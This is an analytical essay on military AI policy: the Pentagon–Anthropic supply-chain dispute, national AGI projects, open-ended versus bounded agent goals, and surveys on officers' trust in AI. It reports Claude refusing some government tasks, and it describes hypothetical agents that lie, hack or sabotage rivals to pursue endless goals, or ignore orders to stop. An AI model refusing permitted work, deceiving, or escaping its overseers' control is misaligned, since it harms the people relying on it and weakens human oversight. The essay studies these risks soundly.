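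The argument is stronger when it concerns what the company trains into the model before delivery. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's observation that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

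The government also feared that Anthropic could secretly change a model before handing it over. Nichols's example of hidden behavior that survived safety training suggests that such a change could be hard to detect. But any supplier could make such a change, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government said it distrusted Anthropic in particular, largely because of the company's conduct in the press.

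Michael also objected to a compromise he said Anthropic had offered in December 2025, under which the department could call the company to ask for an exception. A ship may have only 83 seconds to stop a missile, which is too little time for such a call, though shooting down missiles may not count as lethal autonomous warfare. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses of something the military depends on.

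### The fear that a model will make a mistake

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei told Michael that the company had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

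Besides citing reliability, Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its values and founding purpose, so better test results might not have changed its position. A government can reasonably ask why a company's values should decide what an elected president's forces may lawfully do. But the concern about reliability is consistent with Richard and colleagues' conclusion that testing can support only narrow claims about what an agent will do in the field.

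The government and Anthropic worried about opposite halves of the always/never dilemma. Suppose a model handles 1,000 decisions a day for an air defense crew. If it wrongly refuses one in 10,000, it will refuse a valid request about once every ten days. If it also wrongly approves one attack in 10,000 decisions, and nobody checks, it will attack the wrong aircraft about as often. Training the model to refuse more readily may reduce wrongful attacks but increase wrongful refusals.

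Both fears are about predictability. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Lawyers choose arguments to win cases, so their arguments are modest evidence of what officers want. But a department that worries a model might refuse an order should also worry that an agent might ignore an order to stop.

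### Limits from suppliers and limits from commanders

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He was rejecting a company's limits on its customer, which is different from asking for agents whose commanders set no limits. Under the clause, a general can still order an agent to photograph three river crossings and then stop.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was over who decides how Claude is used. A less reassuring explanation, as with the American position in Geneva, is that officials wanted to be free to change their minds later. The dispute fits Torges's prediction that commanders will resist checks on the orders they give.

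Anthropic fought hardest of the suppliers for limits, but its two prohibitions did not concern open-ended goals either. The one on lethal autonomous warfare limited the authority the military could delegate to the model, and the one on surveillance limited how the military could use the model and against whom. Anthropic's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations, and neither prohibition would obviously have stopped an officer from telling an agent to keep looking for new ways into an enemy's networks.

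The clause does, however, remove one obstacle for an officer who wants an agent to pursue every advantage. If suppliers may not restrict lawful uses, every remaining limit has to come from the law, department policy or the officer giving the order. No law that either side cited forbids a goal without an end point, and the GAO found that project teams follow the department's AI guidelines unevenly.

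### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth proposed a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo in which a planning team called Project Agincourt set the timetable. The team will discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send Trump a candidate for commander by January 7. It wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass a law.

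The command's approved mission is to build affordable unmanned forces quickly, "deliver persistent combat power" and win "the cost exchange". An army wins the cost exchange when, for instance, its $30,000 drone makes the enemy fire a million-dollar missile. Like a navy's mission, the command's has no end point, but a navy still sends its ships on patrols that end. The mission doesn't cover what goals the drones should have or when they may fire. A single commander could impose the same limits on every service's drones, or could push for looser limits because the command's importance depends on how much the military uses drones.

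### Does any passage ask for open-ended goals?

| Passage | What it applies to | Limit it could loosen |
|---|---|---|
| "Military AI Dominance" | The whole department | None directly |
| "From campaign planning to kill chain execution" | The range of tasks for agents | Delegated authority |
| "Any lawful use" | Contracts with suppliers | Suppliers' limits on means and authority |
| "Dynamic pressure with interpretable results" | A project on deterrence | Possibly the goal |
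| "Persistent combat power" | The mission of a headquarters | None directly |

The phrase "dynamic pressure" comes closest to a request for an agent without limits on its goals. It describes Project Grant, which is meant to replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence, or persuading a rival not to attack. Because deterrence is never finished, an agent that recommended patrols, exercises and cyber operations to keep a rival under pressure could always recommend another. But officers could also use such a system to plan a series of limited moves and check the effect of each, and the words "interpretable results" seem to fit that use better.

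The Pentagon doesn't clearly ask for an agent with an open-ended objective in any of these passages. This is weak evidence that it doesn't want one, because it doesn't ask for agents with end points, area limits or off switches in the January memo either. The memo is mostly about speed and refers to a classified annex that could contain either kind of request. The Defense Innovation Unit's $100 million prize is more informative, because the unit asked for commands that include constraints and timing.

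### One buyer among many

The United States is only one government, and Hegseth's policies may not outlast him. His department's attitude to suppliers also may not carry over to countries where companies have less freedom to refuse. In China, a company that rejected the army's terms would be unlikely to win a lawsuit against the defense minister. A Chinese contract without supplier restrictions would therefore be weak evidence of how tightly the army wants to control its agents.

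The nearest comparisons in China and Europe are the *PLA Daily* articles that Lim counted and Britain's JSP 936. Both concern who makes decisions and who is responsible for a system, so they are hard to compare with an American purchasing clause. Russia's objections in Geneva concern what other states may forbid it to do, and they don't show what its generals ask suppliers to build either. A tender from any of these countries that specified how an agent's mission should end would be much better evidence.

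## What proposals for national projects to build advanced AI ask for

The Pentagon signs contracts on the assumption that private companies will build the most advanced AI. Some writers and officials think the government should organize this work itself, as it did with the atomic bomb. Many of them want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, or superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field. They expect such systems to determine who wins wars, so the goals they propose hint at what governments might one day want from military agents.

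### Aschenbrenner's Project

The best-known proposal is *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). He expects the US government to start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and to have superintelligence by 2030. The leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he presents this mainly as a forecast but also calls it the only sane option.

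Whoever runs the project would have "to build AGI, and to build it fast", and also to "stay ahead of adversaries". The second task has no end point and would continue after AGI is built.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes a way to end the race. Once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other rivals a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and give up their own superintelligence projects.

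Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, partly so that it has room to slow down. If a safety problem forced a six-month delay, a country that was 24 months ahead would still be 18 months ahead, but a country that was two months ahead would fall four months behind. Because he is willing to give up part of the lead for safety, he treats it as a threshold to reach rather than a quantity to maximize.

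The deal also depends on AI that its owner can restrain. China would have to believe that American systems would leave it alone once it agreed. Schelling thought every threat needs this kind of assurance. China could not rely on the promise if an American agent kept seeking every advantage over it.

### Dropping the human in the loop

Aschenbrenner predicts that armed forces will soon build AI into their systems, because failing to do so would mean "complete dominance by adversaries". He also expects them to drop the promise to keep a human in the loop, a person who approves what the AI does. He compares this promise to earlier assurances that nobody would connect AI to the internet.

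The comparison is weak evidence because a company gains customers by connecting a chatbot to the internet, while a general who lets strikes go ahead without his approval may lose friendly aircraft, as happened with the Army's Patriot missile system. The prediction also concerns only delegated authority. Aschenbrenner lists "a drone swarm overstepping rules of engagement" among the failures he fears, so he assumes that the swarm will have rules.

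Aschenbrenner also gives the example of a model trained by trial and error to make as much money as it can over a year. It may learn to lie, commit fraud and hack, because these methods work. He wants to add "side-constraints" such as "don't lie" and "don't break the law", but warns that nobody yet knows how to ensure that AI much smarter than its supervisors obeys them. These constraints restrict how the model pursues its goal but don't change the goal. The military equivalent would be an agent told to win by as much as possible within the rules of engagement. Someone can therefore care a great deal about controlling AI and still give it a goal with no end point.

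### From an AGI program to the Genesis Mission

A few months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The top recommendation in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Acquiring AGI is a task with an end, although experts would disagree about when the program had reached it. But the Commission also wanted the pace of spending to serve American leadership in AGI, and that goal has no end, because a country that leads can still lose its lead. The recommendations don't mention AI safety or alignment, or specify what anyone would tell the AGI to do.

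In November 2025, President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project, but its instructions are much more modest. The Department of Energy is to build a computing platform where scientists can train models and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The department also had to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and to try to show the platform working on one of them within 270 days, by August 21, 2026. The order doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

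Scientists can finish a challenge in the Genesis Mission, but the mission has no end date, and officials update the list of challenges every year. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) states a more measurable aim, to double the "productivity and impact" of American research. That aim has a stopping point in principle, though scientists have no agreed way to measure impact.

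The spending also looks spread across many projects rather than concentrated in a crash program to build one machine. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). That averages about $18 million a project.

Trump's order uses the same analogy as the Commission but has a different goal. Proposals show what their advocates want, and governments may adopt little of it. The people who write them are also an unusual group, since someone who doubts there is a race has little reason to design a project to win it.

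### When all AI became "Super Intelligence"

American policy documents became harder to interpret on September 29, 2026, when Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition.

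The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now says that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and "We intend to win it." This sounds like Aschenbrenner's project, but much of it is about market share and education. The site advertises a "Presidential SI Challenge" for schools and predicts that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards. It does not say at what point the race would be won.

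Two other steps that autumn could matter more. Technology executives signed a separate accord on Super Intelligence (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting the intelligence chief in charge suggests a concern with security, but it doesn't show what goals the government would give an agent.

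Proposals from outside the government are often more ambitious. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab, and proposes a secure national project that would also disrupt rivals' projects. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls for the "Free World" to win the AGI race, but warns that any winner would still face existential risks.

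China's published plans are closer to the Genesis Mission. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council set out to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its 2025 "AI Plus" plan sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The 2017 goal is more open-ended than these adoption targets, because a country in first place has to keep defending its position. Neither plan shows what goals the army gives its agents, and a secret program could have a very different mandate.

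### A bomb, a moon landing and a lead

The Manhattan Project was meant to deliver an atomic bomb. Its scientists tested one in July 1945, and the Army handed the project over to a civilian commission at the start of 1947.

The Manhattan Project had an end point, but it did not stop when its original purpose disappeared. The United States began it for fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for that reason. The competition to build bombs continued after the project ended, and by the mid-1960s the United States had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads.

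The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) compares the mission to the Apollo program instead. Apollo wound down more clearly after reaching its goal. Astronauts landed on the moon in 1969, within President Kennedy's deadline, and NASA soon canceled three of the later landings.

| Project | Stated goal | End point |
|---|---|---|
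| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb | A working bomb |
| Apollo | Land astronauts on the moon and bring them back | Their safe return |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Build AGI and stay ahead of adversaries | AGI for the first part, none for the second |
| The Commission's program | Acquire AGI and lead in it | AGI for the first part, none for the second |
| Genesis Mission | Solve scientific challenges and further American dominance | One for each challenge, none for the mission |

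*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. They are a poor guide to when an AI project should stop, because everyone could see that the bomb worked, but AI developers can always train a better model. A lead also depends on rivals' progress, so the United States could meet every technical goal it set and still lose its lead if Chinese researchers progressed faster.

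### From the project's mandate to the agent's orders

A project with an endless mandate doesn't have to build AI with endless goals. A health ministry's job of keeping people healthy never ends, but it involves tasks that can be finished, such as removing a patient's appendix.

Chin and colleagues describe this kind of arrangement as a goal hierarchy, in which lower-level goals serve higher-level ones. To stay in control, an organization needs the goals of its parts to be sufficiently aligned with its overall goals, but they don't have to be the same. In the Genesis Mission, the top goal could be technological dominance, and the next goal down could be a working fusion reactor. At the bottom, a scientist might ask an agent to find the ten alloys most likely to survive the heat inside the reactor, which the agent can do without being told about the goal of dominance.

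The arrangement no longer works if officials also ask an agent to choose the tasks. Suppose they tell a planning agent to keep the United States two years ahead of China. The agent can speed up American research or slow down Chinese research. If sabotage takes fewer resources, the agent has a reason to choose it. An official who reads *America's Superintelligence Project* might even accept that plan, since the paper proposes disrupting rivals. To prevent sabotage, officials would have to forbid attacks on Chinese laboratories or give the agent only research tasks.

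AI research can also become a task with no end point. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million AGIs making a decade's progress in a year by improving AI. Each better model can start work on the next, so "make the model better" is never finished. Managers could order one new model at a time and test it before ordering another, but a mandate to stay ahead gives them a reason not to stop and test. As in the two-state game, rushing could make a loss of control more likely.

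People who want their country to dominate through AI have a strong reason to want obedient AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first country with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect superintelligence to escape human control, and supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many jobs without upsetting the balance of power. The first two groups disagree mainly about whether the builders can keep control. If they can't, their country gains nothing by winning the race. Believers in dominance should therefore want AI that stops when told to, even if they are unwilling to wait while engineers make sure that it will.

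### Rivals who would sabotage the project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang accept much of the dominance doctrine but reject a race for dominance. They suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overpower the others as easily as Spain's conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. They argue that rivals would therefore spy on a country's project to build it, attack the project's computers, and if necessary bomb its data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

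The threat of sabotage could change a government's decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to Blue and its project has a 50% chance of success, so the project is worth 50 on average. If there is an 80% chance that Red will sabotage the project, the chance of success falls to 10% and the project is worth only 10. If each attack also does 20 in damage to Blue, the average loss from attacks is 16, which is more than the project is worth, so Blue is better off without it.

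Aschenbrenner also expects that countries will be strongly tempted to disable rivals' computing clusters before one country pulls too far ahead, but he concludes that the United States should protect its data centers and build up its lead.

Hendrycks and his coauthors may be too confident that sabotage would work. Red can see a large data center from a satellite, but it may not notice a better algorithm, and it could misjudge how close Blue is. It could also attack a project that was never a bid for dominance. A project with a limited purpose should provoke Red less, though a slogan such as "We intend to win it" doesn't help, and outsiders must be able to check the purpose.

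*Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI-enabled weapons as increasingly essential to military strength. It also favors legal frameworks that put basic constraints on how AI agents behave, so wanting to stay competitive is evidently compatible with wanting limits on agents.

### Is anyone else racing?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and can start a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that American claims about a race to superintelligence went beyond the evidence about what China was doing.

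Ó hÉigeartaigh also examined the assumptions behind the strongest version of the race. Amadori and colleagues quote two of them: that AI can speed up AI research, and that beyond some point the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that such a point will come.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders recognized the importance of AGI, and wanted the United States to assume that they would. He did not claim that China was already pursuing AGI as fast as it could. The dispute is therefore partly about how to act on a forecast. If the United States prepares for a Chinese crash program that would otherwise never have happened, its preparations may persuade China to start one.

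*Against Aschenbrenner* objects more broadly to his essay, comparing it to narratives that put national security first, which a 2023 study by Sears found to be the most dangerous kind when great powers face a threat to all of humanity. It also faults him for giving too little thought to a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation.

The practical danger is that officials may loosen limits on military agents to match a rival that has not loosened its own. Talk of a race can make them think they would lose more by keeping limits, and they cannot easily check what goals a rival has given its agents.

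### Proposals for a ban

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern AI possible, signed the statement.

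Aschenbrenner has argued against a pause, and he thinks a treaty would be unstable. He contrasts it with the arms control agreements of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear warheads each, so a country that cheated by building a few more would have gained very little. If a lead of a few months in AI could decide a war, a country that cheated on a pause might gain everything. This objection depends on the assumption that a short lead would be decisive, which is also the weakest part of the case for racing.

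A ban on superintelligence would not restrict the goals states give to less capable agents. A government could obey it and still tell an existing planning system to look for every possible advantage over an enemy. The ban would limit the agent's capability, and so the harm it could do, but the order would still have no end point.

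## What surveys show about predictable and unpredictable machines

Commanders want to predict what their own forces will do without letting the enemy predict it too. With human units they do this by keeping their plans secret, but AI agents make it harder. An agent that always responds to the same situation in the same way is easy for its commander to trust, but an enemy who watches it for a week can learn to trap it. If surprise wins battles, states might accept agents with looser goals to achieve it.

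### Reliable, predictable and understandable machines

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly. Predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do, and understandability is how well they can grasp why it does it. A rifle that always shoots a hand's width to the left is unreliable but predictable, so a soldier can correct for it. A program that recognizes tanks may be right 99 times in 100 for reasons nobody can reconstruct. It is reliable, but nobody can tell in advance when it will mistake a bus for a tank.

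In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes two kinds of predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs in the field as it did in tests, and operationally predictable if people can foresee its individual actions. A drone that maps tunnels may perform as it did in tests, yet nobody can say which way it will turn because nobody knows what it will find underground. Any machine that reacts to its surroundings is operationally unpredictable to some degree.

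Commanders can accept a drone whose turns they can't foresee, as long as it stays in the tunnels. Technical unpredictability is more dangerous, because they can no longer rely on tests to know what to expect. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* describes AI systems that behave predictably in simulations but produce unexpected results in the field, where they face deception and changing conditions. The Pentagon's directive and the Geneva draft both call for weapons whose behavior people can anticipate. But UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's report, pointed out that it was unclear how to measure or enforce suitable levels of predictability.

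### Guarding one of two roads

A simple game shows how a force can be predictable to its commander and still surprise its enemy. Every night, Red sends a raiding party down either the north road or the south road. Blue has one patrol drone, which can guard only one road. Red gets through if it picks the unguarded road.

If Blue's drone always guards the north road, Red soon learns to go south and always gets through. Alternating between the roads is no better once Red notices the pattern. If the drone chooses at random but guards the north road on 70% of nights, Red can go south every time and get through on 70% of nights. But if the drone is equally likely to guard either road, Red gets through half the time whatever it does, even if it knows the odds.

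Blue's best odds aren't always even. Suppose the north road leads to a fuel depot worth 3 to Red, and the south road to a smaller one worth 1. If Blue guards each road half the time, Red goes north and gains an average of 1.5 a night. If Blue guards the north road on 75% of nights, Red gains an average of 0.75 on either road, which is the least Blue can hold it to.

Blue's commander doesn't know where the drone will be on a given night, but with even odds, she can expect it to guard the north road on about 50 of the next 100 nights, and almost certainly on between 35 and 65. She also knows that it will never cross the border to attack Red's camp, because the lottery doesn't include that option. If she needs to know more, headquarters can read each night's draw before the drone leaves, as long as Red can't read it too.

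The drone's mission, to guard one of two roads until dawn, is tightly bounded. So a state can make an agent hard to predict without giving it an open-ended objective. The state needs a list of acceptable actions, a good way to choose among them at random, and a way to keep the choice secret.

### Plans that surprise both sides

The lottery only chooses among actions that Blue's staff has already thought of. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that its makers hadn't foreseen and that commentators at first took for a mistake. An army would like an agent that could beat an enemy general with similarly unexpected moves.

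AlphaGo's move was still legal, because the software accepted only legal moves. A military agent looking for a new way to stop Red's raiders might open a dam and flood the south road. Neither Red nor Blue's commander would expect this, and some of Blue's farmers might live along that road. The commander could prevent such plans by restricting the agent to a list of actions, but this would also rule out good ideas that aren't on the list.

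One compromise is to let the agent invent plans in advance and have officers add the acceptable ones to the list. This works for a campaign that takes weeks to prepare, but not for a fight in which the enemy changes tactics every few minutes. Another is to let the agent invent freely within fixed limits on area, means and time. It can then guard the roads in ways its commander didn't expect, but it can't do anything to the dam. Both compromises protect the dam only if someone foresees the risk to it, or if the limits are broad enough to rule it out anyway.

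The unpredictability of language models is also less useful than Blue's lottery. A model may give different answers to the same question, but its commander doesn't know all the possible answers or their odds, and nobody has tuned those odds against an enemy.

### What officers say they trust

Officers have a practical interest in predictability because they have to work next to the machines. Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports his October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw their generals and admirals. He defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This is close to what Holland Michel calls technical predictability.

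Nearly 100 officers each read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the AI's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and which other countries had the technology. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

The officers' average trust in the AI was 0.59 when it was fully autonomous and 0.68 when it shared control with humans. On the original scale, these scores are about 3.4 and 3.7, so even the fully autonomous AI scored slightly above neutral. Full autonomy lowered trust further when the AI carried out strikes. The officers also trusted AI less when humans operated it entirely by hand than when control was shared, so more human control did not always increase trust.

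Other features affected trust as much as autonomy did, or more. Trust was 0.70 at the highest level of precision and 0.59 at the lowest. The largest number of civilian deaths reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the smallest, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. Trust was no different when China or Russia also had the technology. This is some evidence against the idea that officers drop their doubts when a rival moves ahead, though an officer might distrust a weapon and still want it.

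The survey's questions fit battlefield decisions better than strategic ones, such as whether to go to war, because the officers read about a technology used by Army forces in a war already under way. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute he treats them as evidence about the battlefield. He also says there that the sample doesn't represent the US military. A month after the survey, Lushenko gave it to nearly 500 students training to become officers. They trusted the AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially when the systems contributed a lot to the mission.

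For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. They asked whether advanced AI could independently manage "precisely defined and limited military operations", including giving orders to soldiers. This is the survey question closest to a choice between bounded and open-ended missions. Even with a bounded mission, giving AI such wide authority worried many officers, who objected that humans must make decisions about lethal force. Some would let AI command other machines but not people, and many found it hard to say what "strictly limited" means.

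The Finnish officers were less cautious when asked about banning whole uses of AI. When Turunen and Keinonen asked whether AI should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring, many thought this would weaken their own forces. In autumn 2025, most answered that AI should be used as widely as possible, arguing that limits would give the adversary an advantage. Finland's border with Russia may explain why rivalry mattered more to these officers than to those in Lushenko's survey.

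The Finnish officers also considered whether to refrain from cyber operations whose exact consequences are unknown. Several answered that artillery has uncertain consequences too, and that assessing the risks is enough. They would accept more uncertainty if their country's existence were at stake and less if they were attacking, which fits limited-war theory.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

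Human approval limits a machine only if the human sometimes refuses. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia, responded to advice from an AI or a human analyst. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. They then usually received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched after the AI's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to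 make people more willing to defer to a machine. But these figures include sensible switches to correct answers as well as switches caused by bias.

Three years later, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those shares include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

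The cadets responded to evidence about reliability. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was still going on. It hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Their training may explain this, but they were also much better at the task. They got 77% of practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference.

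Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is less convincing because they seem to have included trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, which should produce about 524 trials, close to the 516 they counted.

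Stronger evidence of aversion comes from Israel, where researchers tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 military personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) found strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adding explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful judgments. People may therefore accept machines they can understand more readily than machines that are merely accurate. This preference could weaken limits as well as strengthen them, since a bad recommendation can come with a convincing explanation. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which poor explanations increased misplaced trust.

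### Voters and rivals

Voters can also affect which weapons a democracy builds. A Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. As the security dilemma would suggest, opinion changed when the question supposed that another country was developing them. But respondents could support building such weapons and still want tight control over them.

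ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that supporters of both parties wanted humans to control military AI, based on a survey of 1,976 American adults in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Concern about losing control extends beyond the public. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security, 33% of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it.

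### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling described a situation in which a government might want less control over its forces. Suppose Red invades a small country and threatens a nuclear strike if Blue interferes. Blue has nuclear weapons too, so carrying out the threat would be suicidal, and Blue may not believe Red would do it. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which Red creates a danger that war will start even though neither side chooses it.

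He compared this to two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both. Suppose Blue would gain 10 by interfering and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If Blue believes that interfering carries even a 2% risk of war, its average loss from war is 20, which is more than it would gain, so it stays out.

Automation is a related way to make a threat believable. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window shows the other that he can't swerve. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether handing a nuclear decision to a computer makes a threat believable in the same way.

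British survey participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read an explicit nuclear threat. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Both explicit threats worked better than the vague warning. In the first study, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft in Estonia rose from 35% to 56%, and support for NATO using them fell from 54% to 45%.

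Automating the threat had these further effects, compared with leaving the decision to Putin:

| Participants | Perceived chance of a nuclear strike if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross it | Perceived chance of an accidental strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
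| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The first version told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies, which made those studies a harder test. The legislators' answers matter most because legislators are closest to the people who would decide, but nine points is only ten or eleven of the 117 legislators. They were less willing to defy the machine even though they didn't think it was more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators felt less sure of their estimates, or that a machine would give them a better excuse to back down.

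The strategy has serious drawbacks for the state that uses it. A faulty sensor could start a war when nobody has crossed a red line. If both sides use the strategy, neither can back down to avoid disaster. The rival also has to know the system is on. In the experiment, British and American intelligence confirmed it, but a real government might suspect a bluff. Explicit threats also made the public more willing to raise defense spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings don't mean states should build such systems. Soviet commanders rejected a fully automatic trigger for Perimeter.

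Even if automated threats work, they are a reason to delegate authority to a machine, not to give it an open-ended goal. The launcher in the experiment has one trigger and one response, and it frightens people because they know what it will do. An agent told to seek every advantage would make a poor threat, because Blue couldn't tell what would trigger it or whether backing down would stop it.

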